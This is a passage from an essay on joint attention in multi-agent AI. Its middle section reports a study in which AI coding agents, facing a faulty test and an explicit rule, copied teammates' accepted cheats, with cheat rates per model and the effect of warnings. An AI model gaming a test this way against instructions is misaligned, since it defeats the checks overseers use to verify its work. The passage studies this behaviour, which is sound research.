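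Matching another agent's attention is a particularly bad idea when the goal is to check that agent's work. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the bugs in a program. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 1%, but if the second looks only where the first looked, the pair could miss close to 10%. The second reviewer may need to know which files the first has read, but should probably decide what looks suspicious before finding out what the first thought.

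### Copying a partner's bad habits

A learner that picks up useful skills from its partners may pick up bad habits too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Many agents could also see a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. The table shows how many agents cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

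| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Copying wasn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

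These agents were reading each other's code, so this isn't a test of joint attention. Some of the effect may not be social, because a teammate's cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that honest code always failed. But the same danger applies to any method that rewards a novice for matching an expert. If the expert attends to a loophole in the scoring, Lee and colleagues' bonus will reward the novice for attending to it too.

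Communication between agents can also prevent copying. In another of Vaid's experiments, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat: 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. The system's rewards therefore matter at least as much as what teammates point out to each other.

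### Inspiration without fidelity

A method inspired by joint attention can work despite these objections. An engineer who wants two agents to pick the same card doesn't need to settle whether machines could ever have joint attention as people do. Kaplan and Hafner describe two positions on that question. On the strong view, machines will one day share experiences as people do. On the weak view, they can capture only isolated parts of joint attention, such as looking at the same object, because only living things have goals of their own.

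In describing MATE, Benintendi and colleagues cite natural pedagogy for the idea that partners need to focus on relevant objects. Part of that theory is in doubt, since infants also follow the gaze of a woman who has only shivered. That doubt doesn't affect the finding that MATE's performance fell to chance without the component that ties attention to objects. Because this finding doesn't depend on facts about infants, it also can't support any theory about them.

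Resemblance to human joint attention matters more if the agent will work with people. Two MATE agents can use any signal that both have learned to interpret, but a person will glance, point, look away to think and sometimes stare at nothing. Research on children can then help designers choose what to test, such as whether an agent can tell when a look is meant for it. The agent still has to pass those tests with real people, including some who aren't trying to help it.
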